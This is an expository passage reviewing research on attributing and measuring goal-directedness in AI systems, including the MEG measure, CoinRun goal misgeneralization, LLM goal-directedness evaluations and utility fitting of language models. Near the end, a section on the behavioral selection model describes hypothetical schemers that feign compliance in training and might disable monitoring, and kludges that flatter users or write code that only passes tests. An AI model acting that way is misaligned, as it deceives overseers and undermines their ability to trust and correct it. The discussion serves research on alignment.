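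McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, and that only deterministic policies are. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs. As with the dogmatic prior, they construct a world in which the first departure from the policy makes success impossible. They describe the result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognize agents by their behavior, and they name Orseau and colleagues' approach as one that has to overcome it.

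The theorem threatens that approach less than it seems to, because it shows that a suitable attribution exists, while Orseau and colleagues ask how probable it is. If we halve the probability for each bit of length, an attribution that spells out a 200-bit policy starts with a probability of about 2⁻²⁰⁰, which cancels whatever it gains by predicting the policy perfectly. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework doesn't yet distinguish better attributions from worse ones, and they doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent by a belief that it must do exactly what it does. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) similarly examines whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with having beliefs and goals, instead of comparing how well different descriptions predict it.

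The framework does show that we don't need to invent new beliefs for the system at every step. If a teleo-environment fits a policy now, an updated version will fit what the policy does after the next observation. But the update has to assume that the system hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose a robot needs one success, and its first attempt works 90 percent of the time, but it can't tell whether the attempt worked. If it worked, pressing the left button would produce a second success, which the robot doesn't need. If it failed, pressing the right button would produce the first. The robot should therefore press the right button. An observer who assumed that the robot was still trying to succeed would conclude that it believed its first attempt had failed, although failure was only 10 percent likely.

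### Describing the world instead of the agent

The title of Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) sounds like the same proposal, but the post is about the length of a description of the *world*. Take any utility function u over finitely many outcomes, and give each outcome x a probability proportional to 2 to the power of u(x). An efficient code for these probabilities then uses

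−log₂ P(x) = c − u(x)

bits for outcome x, where c is a constant. If three outcomes have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and their codes take about 0.8, 1.8 and 2.8 bits. Each extra unit of utility saves one bit. So an agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in this code.

This works for every utility function, including the indicator utility of the twitching robot. We build a code that gives the shortest codeword to the robot's actual twitches. The equivalence therefore can't tell us which systems have goals, and it doesn't imply that an agent's behavior has a short description.

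It also doesn't imply that an agent will make the world simple in any ordinary sense. A commenter imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and a person who dislikes a random quarter of them. If this person gets everything they want, the description of the world's state shortens only from 100 bits to about 99.6.

### Thermostats, bad navigators and memorized routes

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "if it's colder than the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. This is true only if we don't count the length of the planner, which gets from the goal to the behavior by working out that heating a room makes it warmer. For a single thermostat, counting the planner makes the direct rule shorter. But if we are describing everything in a house, including several people and a cat, and already need a planner for them,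 the thermostat's goal adds no more length than its rule. So whether we should attribute a goal to a thermostat can depend on what else we are describing. We should expect this if attributing a goal is a way of shortening a description, but it would be strange if a goal were a part inside the thermostat.

An incompetent agent can pass the test if its errors are rare enough. Suppose the robot in the single maze goes the wrong way in some cells. We then have to specify how many cells, which ones, and which of the three wrong actions it takes in each. With 5 errors this takes about 41 bits, so mentioning the goal still saves about 32. With 11 errors it saves only 2 bits, and with 12 the description is longer than the table. Over ten mazes, the same goals and planner would still save a few bits if the robot went wrong in half of the cells.

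Errors with a common cause take far fewer bits to describe. Suppose the robot goes wrong in 20 cells because it treats one open doorway as a wall. Listing the errors separately takes about 107 bits, which is more than the goal saves. But if the maze is a ten-by-ten grid, there are only 180 pairs of neighboring cells, so we can name the doorway in about 8 bits and add a short instruction to the planner. The robot then has a goal and a false belief, and we would miss the false belief if we could describe its errors only with an error rate.

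Suppose that an engineer calculates the shortest route from every cell and copies the answers into a second robot, which just looks up its moves. As long as nothing in the maze changes, it behaves exactly like the robot that plans, so the shortest description of its behavior still mentions the goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of result. Their example is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but it's easy to say that it wants to win. This is fine if attributing a goal is a claim about what predicts behavior, but not if it is a claim about what causes it. We could tell the two robots apart by adding a wall to the maze, since only the one that plans would find a new route.

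The test is also hard to pass on a short record. Ten moves take only 20 bits to list, so a description that includes a 120-bit planner can't be shorter. Even if the robot never makes a mistake, we would have to see it move from 64 different cells before the goal and planner became shorter than a list. People attribute goals much faster than this, probably because they already have a planner that they use for everyone. Orseau and colleagues' method has the same advantage, because it doesn't count the planner's length. There are only four possible goals, so it takes just 2 bits to specify which balloon is the triangle's goal.

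A few moves may not be enough to identify the goal. When the triangle changed its target halfway, its early moves ruled out one balloon, and entering a corridor made this clearer, but the method couldn't yet identify which of the other three it was heading for. If we have a particular utility function in mind from the start, we don't need any bits to choose one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure that covers this case.

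## Measuring how well a goal predicts a known policy

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, of how much knowing a particular goal would help someone predict what a system does, given that the system's policy is known. It builds on Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps us predict behavior. To use this idea, they have to specify what behavior a goal predicts, and they don't want it to be perfect behavior, because then a single mistake would count decisively against the goal.

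Instead, they consider agents at every level of competence. Take a utility function U. For each level of expected utility that some policy achieves, find the policy that achieves it while acting as randomly as possible, where entropy measures the randomness. Let Π_U be the set of these policies. The score of the real policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(a | x) − log(1/n) ) ]

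Here x is the information the system has when it acts, a is the action it takes, and n is the number of actions it could have taken. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E_π averages over what happens when the system follows π. The first logarithm measures how well π′ predicts an action, and the second measures how well a uniform guess does. Taking the maximum selects the level of competence that best predicts the system.

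### The mouse in bits

The mouse in the two-armed maze now gets just one trial. A coin toss decides which arm holds the cheese, and the mouse can smell where it is. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it walks to the cheese and −1 if it walks the other way.

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 percent of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It could achieve this by going for the cheese every time it is on the left and 60 percent of the time when it is on the right. The most random way is to go for the cheese 80 percent of the time, whichever side it is on. Using the most random policy means assuming nothing about the mouse except how well it does.

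Suppose the real mouse does go for the cheese 80 percent of the time on either side. The best predictor in the set gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. Its average score is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72, while a uniform guess scores log₂ 0.5 = −1. The mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they report this as 0.19, and a perfect mouse as 0.69 instead of 1.)

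| What the mouse does | Best prediction for the cheese side | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Chooses at random | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0 | 1 |

The mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but not by way of the cheese, which it finds half the time by luck.

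The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always takes it, because the set also contains policies that do worse than chance. A mouse can get the lowest possible expected utility, −1, only by walking away from the cheese every time. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the score should reflect how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance is an accident, and a mouse that never reaches the cheese is probably not just unlucky.

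It also means that "wants cheese" and "wants to avoid cheese" get the same score for any mouse, much as Anna's chess moves fit both wanting to win and wanting to lose. For anyone who dislikes this, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the policy does worse than chance at the goal. This assumes that agents are better than chance at getting what they want.

### Properties of the measure

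Multiplying a utility function by 2 doesn't change the preferences it represents, so it shouldn't change the score. In a Markov decision process, the most random policies choose each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the utility the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, plus a bonus for acting randomly later. The number β stands for competence. It is 0 for a random agent, large for a nearly optimal one, and negative for one that does worse than chance. If we fixed β at 1, we would predict the perfect mouse's choice with a probability of 0.88 under U and 0.98 under 2U, and it would seem to want the cheese more under 2U. MEG avoids this by using the best β for each utility function, which is half as large for 2U as for U.

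A policy that chooses uniformly at random always scores 0. The highest possible score is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of available actions, and a policy reaches it if it is the unique best or the unique worst. The maximum for ten choices between two actions is therefore 10 bits. A score of 5 bits could come from five perfect choices or from many mediocre ones. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than purely random.

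The measure is limited because it compares a goal's predictions only with random behavior. If the cheese were always on the left, the mouse that always turns left would score 1 bit for wanting cheese, although "it turns left" predicts its behavior just as well. Orseau and colleagues' method, which compares agents with devices, would take that simpler explanation into account.

If a system's actions can't affect a utility function, its score for that function is 0. The twitching robot therefore scores 0 for every utility function that depends only on where it is, because twitching doesn't move it.

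MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about goals that are means to other goals. Suppose the mouse's actions today can affect next week's outcome only through the state of the maze tomorrow. The mouse then scores at least as high for some utility function on tomorrow's state as it does for any utility function on next week's outcome. The proof gives each possible state tomorrow a utility equal to the expected utility of next week's outcome given that state. Both utility functions then give every policy the same expected utility, so they make the same predictions. We can therefore look for long-term goals without watching the mouse for a long time, but we can't use the score to tell whether it wants tomorrow's state for its own sake.

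### When nobody knows the utility function

We might suspect that a recommendation algorithm is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take a whole class of utility functions and use the highest score any of them gets. The class can include every function of a chosen variable. If the variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three possibilities: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers not getting it, or doesn't care.

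The procedure for scoring a known utility function starts with some β and compares the expected utility of the real policy with that of the predictor. It raises β if the real policy does better and lowers β if it does worse, until it reaches the best β. When the utility function is unknown, a neural network represents it, and the procedure adjusts the network and β together. That search can get stuck, so it gives only a lower bound on the score. Both procedures require running different policies in the environment, so a recording of the system's behavior is not enough.

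The test environment is a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets 10 points in the goal square in the top right corner, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than its chosen move would take it.

In one experiment, they made the goal easier to reach by extending it over more squares, and scored an optimal policy each time:

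| Length of the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls at first because more policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score for the best utility function stays high because the optimal policy goes to the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does.

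The researchers optimized the agent for the larger goal, but the search returns a narrower one. A utility function scores higher the better it fits the details of the agent's behavior, even if those details are just the easiest way to achieve something broader. In the row for a single goal square, the search found a function that scored lower than the true reward, so the search can miss the highest-scoring function.

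The other experiment used policies that sometimes acted at random. When they did so 10 percent of the time, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best function found. When they did so half the time, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9.

The score for the true reward is only 2.4 even though 90 percent of the actions are still deliberate, whereas an optimal policy scored 37.8 for the one-square goal. A likely reason is that the predictor assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, while these policies step toward the cliff as often as they take a harmless detour. To account for the steps toward the cliff, the predictor has to treat the agent as much less competent overall. MEG allows for more mistakes than a test for optimal behavior does, but it still assumes that worse mistakes are rarer.

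### Which utility functions to allow

If we allow indicator utilities, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because it is uniquely optimal under its own.

The problem also applies to policies that randomize. The robot that twitches 80 percent of the time scores 0.28 bits for the reward log π, which makes its exact probabilities optimal for an agent with an entropy bonus. If we allow every utility function, the score measures only how far a policy is from random, so attributing a goal to the policy tells us nothing more.

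MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any measure of goal-directedness needs some way to avoid utility functions that "overfit" the policy, and theirs lets us choose variables that exclude the system's own actions. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful.

The robot with two rooms shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose it starts in a random room and makes one move. These are its scores, in bits, for the best utility function in each class:

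| Policy | Utility depends only on the room reached | Utility can also depend on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1 | 1 |
| Go to B | 1 | 1 |
| Never move | 0 | 1 |
| Always move | 0 | 1 |

A high score is informative in the middle column because half of the policies don't get one. In the last column, a high score shows only that the policy is deterministic. So the measure doesn't refute the vacuity objection by itself. It gives a precise answer once someone has decided which utility functions count, and how informative that answer is depends on the decision.

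A restrictive class may leave out something the robot cares about, such as how often its motor runs. The robot could then pursue that goal perfectly and still score 0. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there isn't one.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

The philosopher Nina Rajcic and the computer scientist Anders Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They present a series of variations on the mouse example, but MEG handles some of them better than they suggest.

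Suppose there is no cheese in the maze. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, so every mouse has a MEG of 0 bits, which means that the goal doesn't help us predict what the mouse does. Because a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable here from one that pursues the cheese as well as possible, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed toward anything it can't influence. They acknowledge the score of 0 in a footnote, but reply that since 0 is also the highest score anyone can get in this maze, all behaviors are equally directed toward the cheese. They are equally directed only in the sense that none of them is directed toward it at all, since MEG is a number of bits, not a percentage of the best available score.

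A harder case is a mouse that is searching every corner where the cheese used to be, an hour after someone removed it. Most people would say that the mouse is looking for cheese, but it still scores 0 for getting cheese because MEG uses the real effects of the mouse's actions, and the mouse is acting on a false belief about them.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether MEG can handle this depends on how we model it, because the mouse's choices might lead to different states with the same utility. The theorem about actions that can't affect the utility might then not apply. But the definition still gives 0, because when every policy has the same expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it is the uniform one, which predicts no better than guessing. The mouse could get a higher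 score only under a different utility function, one that depends on which way it falls in.

Their question about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now, claim it for later, or just legally own it. If all the cheese in the maze is cheddar, "wants cheese" and "wants cheddar" make the same predictions and get the same score. With cheddar at one end and brie at the other, a mouse that always chose the cheddar would score 1 bit for wanting cheddar and 0 for wanting any cheese. So MEG can separate the two goals, but only in an environment where they predict different behavior. Someone also has to think of both goals first, and no list of candidates will include every distinction that might matter to a mouse.

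Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. Each mouse can see what the other decides, and they move at the same time, so their decisions depend on each other in a loop. MEG's causal diagrams don't allow such loops. Game theory methods can handle them, but the calculations quickly become impractical. The mice may also have to reason about each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

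We can remove the loop by letting each mouse see only what the other did a moment earlier. If we also know the second mouse's policy, we can treat that mouse as part of the maze and score the first one as before. This works less well if the second mouse is learning, because the policy we treated as fixed will change in response to the first mouse. It also doesn't reduce the computation needed for large problems. The objection is a good argument against applying MEG to a busy market or a group of interacting AI systems, but it doesn't show that the mice have no measurable goals.

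Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They recommend studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of many agents. Later in the paper, though, they say they are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where appropriate.

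The milder position seems right. MEG depends on choices about what counts as a decision and which utility functions to consider, but two people who agree on those choices will calculate the same score for the same policy, even if they hoped for a different one. Clark similarly answers the worry that goals are just interpretations by saying that the measure makes the interpretation explicit. He adds that a high score shows only that some utility function fits the behavior well, not that the function is the agent's own.

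*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalizes the point, arguing that whether a system is an agent always depends on a reference frame, which includes commitments such as where we draw the boundary between the system and its environment. Speed also depends on a reference frame, and it isn't subjective. But physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and there is no such rule for converting a score based on rooms into a score based on actions. The paper leaves a precise mathematical account of its frames to future research. Until someone provides one, two researchers who choose different classes of utility functions may have no way to settle their disagreement.

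### Trying and being able

A weak agent can try hard and still behave almost randomly. MEG gives it a low score because its goal doesn't help much in predicting its actions. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, take a different approach and ask how much of its ability a system uses. (Rohin Shah, who came up with the twitching robot, is one of the authors.) Their measure is

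GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its capabilities allow − random performance)

where each performance is an expected total reward. Suppose random choices produce towers with an average height of 15 cm, a model's abilities would allow it to average 17.5 cm, and it actually averages 17 cm. Its score is 2/2.5 = 0.8. A model with worse abilities could score 1 by building lower towers, as long as it did its best.

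Everitt and colleagues measure what a model is capable of by splitting a task into parts and testing each part separately. In their simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks provided. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 percent. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulate a model that makes the same estimation errors and picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

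The other tasks involve dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model knows the heights and only has to name the best arrangement. In another, it also has to build the towers, while 20 percent of its actions go wrong and random Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines everything, so the model has to measure the blocks, plan and build.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three, four or five blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and the researchers couldn't rule out that these two were fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured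 each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but it didn't, and it built a suboptimal tower.

The scores reflected more than the models' ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

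The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain why the models did worse. When the researchers guided the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a short test than on a long task. If it puts equally little effort into both, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high. A low score also doesn't mean that the model lacks goals. Developers may have trained it to give short answers or finish quickly, and it might be pursuing those goals instead of building a good tower.

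Everitt and colleagues avoid the vacuity objection by choosing the goal in advance. If they had used a deterministic model's own indicator utility as the reward, the model would have scored 1, because no policy could do better. Their results are informative because they used the height of a tower as the reward, which models can and do fail to maximize.

### Measuring behavior against beliefs

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) address the problem of the mouse with a false belief. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to find its way to a goal square on grids that it could see in full as text. It made the optimal move 97.3 percent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7 percent of the time on 15 by 15 grids.

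When the researchers put a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. Assuming that the model wants to reach the goal square predicts most of its moves, and adding an attraction to keys predicts more of them.

The model might make other mistakes because it misreads the map. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to work out from the model's internal activity what it represented in each square, such as a wall, an open space or the goal. The network was right about roughly 70 percent of squares. Its maps usually put the agent and the goal close to their true positions, but showed walls poorly. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on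 the reconstructed map.

This is a better way to attribute beliefs than inventing whatever world would make a policy optimal, as McGregor and colleagues do in their theorem. Arghal and colleagues trained their network to match the real grid, not to make the model's moves look optimal, so training didn't reward it for inventing a new belief to explain each mistake. But some mistakes would look optimal on almost any inaccurate map, so not all of the 57.9 percent is evidence of false beliefs. Overall, the real grid fit the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed maps did. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced each blurry map to a single position for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, though extra positions also make it easier for a move to count as optimal.

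It also isn't clear that the model uses these maps to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where they had read the maps, the model's choices didn't change. They could change its choices only by replacing activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its answer. Rajcic and Søgaard warn that the same goal can take many different forms inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given only the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. They acknowledge that a different classifier might have succeeded.

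## Testing a goal attribution on new situations

We can test a goal attribution by choosing the goal to fit some of a system's behavior, then using it to predict the rest, which is called *held-out* data. The attribution is informative if the goal predicts this data better than descriptions that mention no goal.

An indicator utility fitted to past behavior fails this test. Suppose we watch an agent play ten levels of a video game in which it has to reach a coin. An indicator utility for the buttons it pressed fits all ten levels. But the eleventh level has a new layout, so all its histories are new, and we can assign them any utilities without worsening the fit to the first ten levels. The goal of reaching the coin also fits those ten levels, and it lets us predict where the agent will go in the eleventh once we see where the coin is.

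The test is closely related to description length. With −log₂ P bits for each action, as before, the total for a whole record is

Σ −log₂ P(action) = −log₂ (product of all the P's)

so the shortest code belongs to the model that gave the highest probability to what the system actually did. Suppose that in each of ten new levels the agent has to turn left or right, and we give the coin's side a probability of 0.9. If the agent goes to the coin nine times, the record takes 9 × 0.15 + 3.32, or about 4.7 bits. The indicator utility can only guess, which takes 10 bits. If the agent goes to the coin just once, our code takes about 30 bits, and we would have done better by guessing.

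Because we choose the goal before seeing the new behavior, a goal that just lists the old behavior gets no credit for fitting it perfectly. We therefore don't have to penalize that goal for its length, or agree on a programming language for measuring that length. But the result depends on which new situations we test on. If they are too similar to the old ones, a wrong goal can predict the behavior in them perfectly.

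### The coin at the end of the level

This happened with CoinRun, a game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only way to earn a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play the game from the pixels on the screen. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a few. In every training level, the coin was next to the wall at the right end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. They call this *goal misgeneralization*: an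 agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

Nobody could have predicted this from the training levels alone, because getting the coin and reaching the right end took the agent to the same place, and a reward for either would have come at the same moment. If we start with even odds on the two goals, the odds are still even after any number of these levels. A single level with the coin elsewhere can change them. Suppose that on such a level a coin-seeking agent would detour to the coin with probability 0.9, and a right-seeking agent with probability 0.1. If the agent runs straight past the coin, the odds become 9 to 1 in favor of "go right".

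Counting how often the agent gets the coin can be misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels with a moved coin. This is weak evidence of an interest in coins, because a baseline agent got it 55.50 percent of the time. An agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. If we predict that the agent gets the coin 95 percent of the time, we need about 1.8 bits per level to record the results. Predicting 55.5 percent reduces this to about 0.98 bits, barely better than the 1 bit we would need by guessing. But "it goes right" also predicts where the agent ends up when it misses the coin.

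The agent might also have learned to look for a wall rather than to go right, because the coin was always beside a wall in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this with an end wall that the agent could walk through.

| Supposed goal | Coin at the right end | Coin moved | Wall it can walk through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs to the right end | Runs to the coin | Runs to the coin |
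| Reach the wall | Runs to the right end | Runs to the right end | Stays at the wall |
| Go right | Runs to the right end | Runs to the right end | Keeps going |

The agent kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. Its network has one part that chooses actions and another, the *critic*, that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that it would stay at the wall.

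Langosco and colleagues also used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of ability. They moved the goal square in a small grid and recorded what different policies did. For a policy that went to the goal's old position, the description of its behavior based on goals was less than half as long as the description based on devices. Another policy had memorized one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. Its device description was slightly shorter, and the method gave only a 7 percent probability that it was an agent. The researchers say this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where it is also hard to say in advance which goals are likely.

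When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result, then found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level could find them anywhere in the level.

The training method also affects which goal an agent learns. *CoinRun* describes an agent that first trained with the coin at the right end, then kept learning, without rewards, on levels where the coin had been moved. It went back for coins where the standard agent stayed stuck. So the original levels and rewards were compatible with learning either to get the coin or to go right, and the standard method happened to favor going right.

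### Probable and predictive objectives

Many arguments about the dangers of AI infer what a system will do in new situations from its objective. A forum post from January 2023 proposes that these arguments need a definition of "objective" that meets two conditions. The definition should be *probable*, meaning that we can confidently expect future AI systems to have an objective in this sense, and *predictive*, meaning that knowing a system's objective lets us predict what it will do in new situations.

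The post argues that for systems built from large neural networks, no available definition meets both conditions:

| What "objective" means | Probable | Predictive |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function used in training | Yes | No |
| A measure that guides an explicit search inside the system | Not clearly | Yes |
| Any utility function that fits what the system would do in every situation | Yes | No |
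| A simple utility function that fits what it would do in every situation | Not clearly | Yes |
| A utility function that fits what it did in training | Yes | No |

The CoinRun agent illustrates the first row, since it was rewarded for getting the coin but ran to the end of the level. The third row is the vacuity objection. The agent also illustrates the last row, because both "get the coin" and "go right" fit its training. We could try to improve the last row by choosing the simplest utility function that fits, because neural networks tend to learn simple things. But "get the coin" and "go right" are both simple, and it wasn't obvious beforehand which would be simpler for the network.

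The post suggests talking less about objectives and stating the prediction directly, with the reason for it. For CoinRun, someone might have said, "It has always run to the right end. When the coin moves, I expect it to follow the coin, because that is what we rewarded." Stating the reason makes its weakness easier to see. Some predictions about new situations are much safer and don't need a goal at all. The post gives the example of predicting that GPT-3 would continue an unfamiliar English sentence in English.

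A reader objected that the same reasoning would, absurdly, stop us from explaining people by their goals. The author replied that we know a lot about people from experience and from our own minds, and that we lack this kind of evidence about AI. The reader then asked about octopuses bred for intelligence for a century. The author accepted that if the octopuses had always done X, we should probably expect them to keep doing X, which is close to saying that X is their goal, but would predict this with much less confidence than the reader.

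Krakovna and Kramar's model, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training, is one attempt to meet both conditions. Another approach is to ask which motivations training would select. This is the idea of the *behavioral selection model*, from a post of December 2025. As the follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains, the model looks for patterns of thought that lead an AI to act in ways that make training preserve those same patterns. It describes three kinds of AI that could do well:

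- A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants something closely connected with selection, such as reward.
- A *schemer* wants something else in the long run, and tries to be selected so that it can get it later.
- A *kludge* has a collection of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering users or writing code that only passes the tests.

If all three of these are as good as possible at being selected, they behave identically in training, so an AI that cheats on a programming test could be any of them. Once people start using the AI, a schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge is unlikely to carry out a plan so different from anything in its training.

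The behavioral selection model therefore has the CoinRun problem on a larger scale. It narrows down which motivations are probable, but we need further evidence to choose between them. The follow-up post also says that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection, which might be the main influence on what it wants.

### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Language models are a harder case than game-playing agents because nobody gives them a single coin to reach. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer such models' values from their choices. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

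To fit these answers they used a *Thurstonian model*, in which the utility of an outcome varies randomly from one question to the next. If outcome x has an average utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the kayak averages 1, a horse averages 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84 percent.

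A utility function of this kind could easily fail to fit a language model's choices. There are 124,750 pairs of outcomes, so a model that never changed its answer to a given pair could answer in 2¹²⁴⁷⁵⁰ ways. Only about 2³⁷⁶⁷ of these correspond to a ranking of the outcomes. We could fit all the others too if we counted an outcome as different whenever the alternative changed, but Mazeika and colleagues count a kayak as the same outcome whatever the alternative is.

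They found that the larger a model was, the better its fitted utilities predicted held-out choices. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected if preferences were random. They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

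In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcomes, including government policies and saving the lives of different animals. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. The lowest figure for any combination of model and kind of outcome was 88.9 percent.

### Do the answers depend on the order of the options?

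Critics of *Utility Engineering* pointed out that models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. In some cases, the order of the options influenced the choice more than their content did. One commenter took this as a sign that the preferences were weak at best, and that the researchers might not be measuring what they thought.

Mazeika and colleagues had already averaged over both orders of the options. They replied that always picking "A" is how some models express indifference when they have to choose. For example, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but it took the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. Averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

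This is a good answer to the claim that the models have no preferences, but it doesn't show that they are expressing indifference. Suppose a model has a slight preference for the car and a slightly stronger tendency to say "A". It would also pick "A" in both orders when the offers were close, and follow its preference when they were far apart. Averaging would help too, because the tendency to say "A" would favor each outcome equally often.

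One could instead let models say they have no preference. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends", they chose one of these for 48.2 to 100 percent of questions about their stated preferences. These answers don't always show indifference, since "depends" can be a sensible answer to a moral question, but they do suggest that forced choices can make a model's preferences look more definite than they are.

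### One utility function or several

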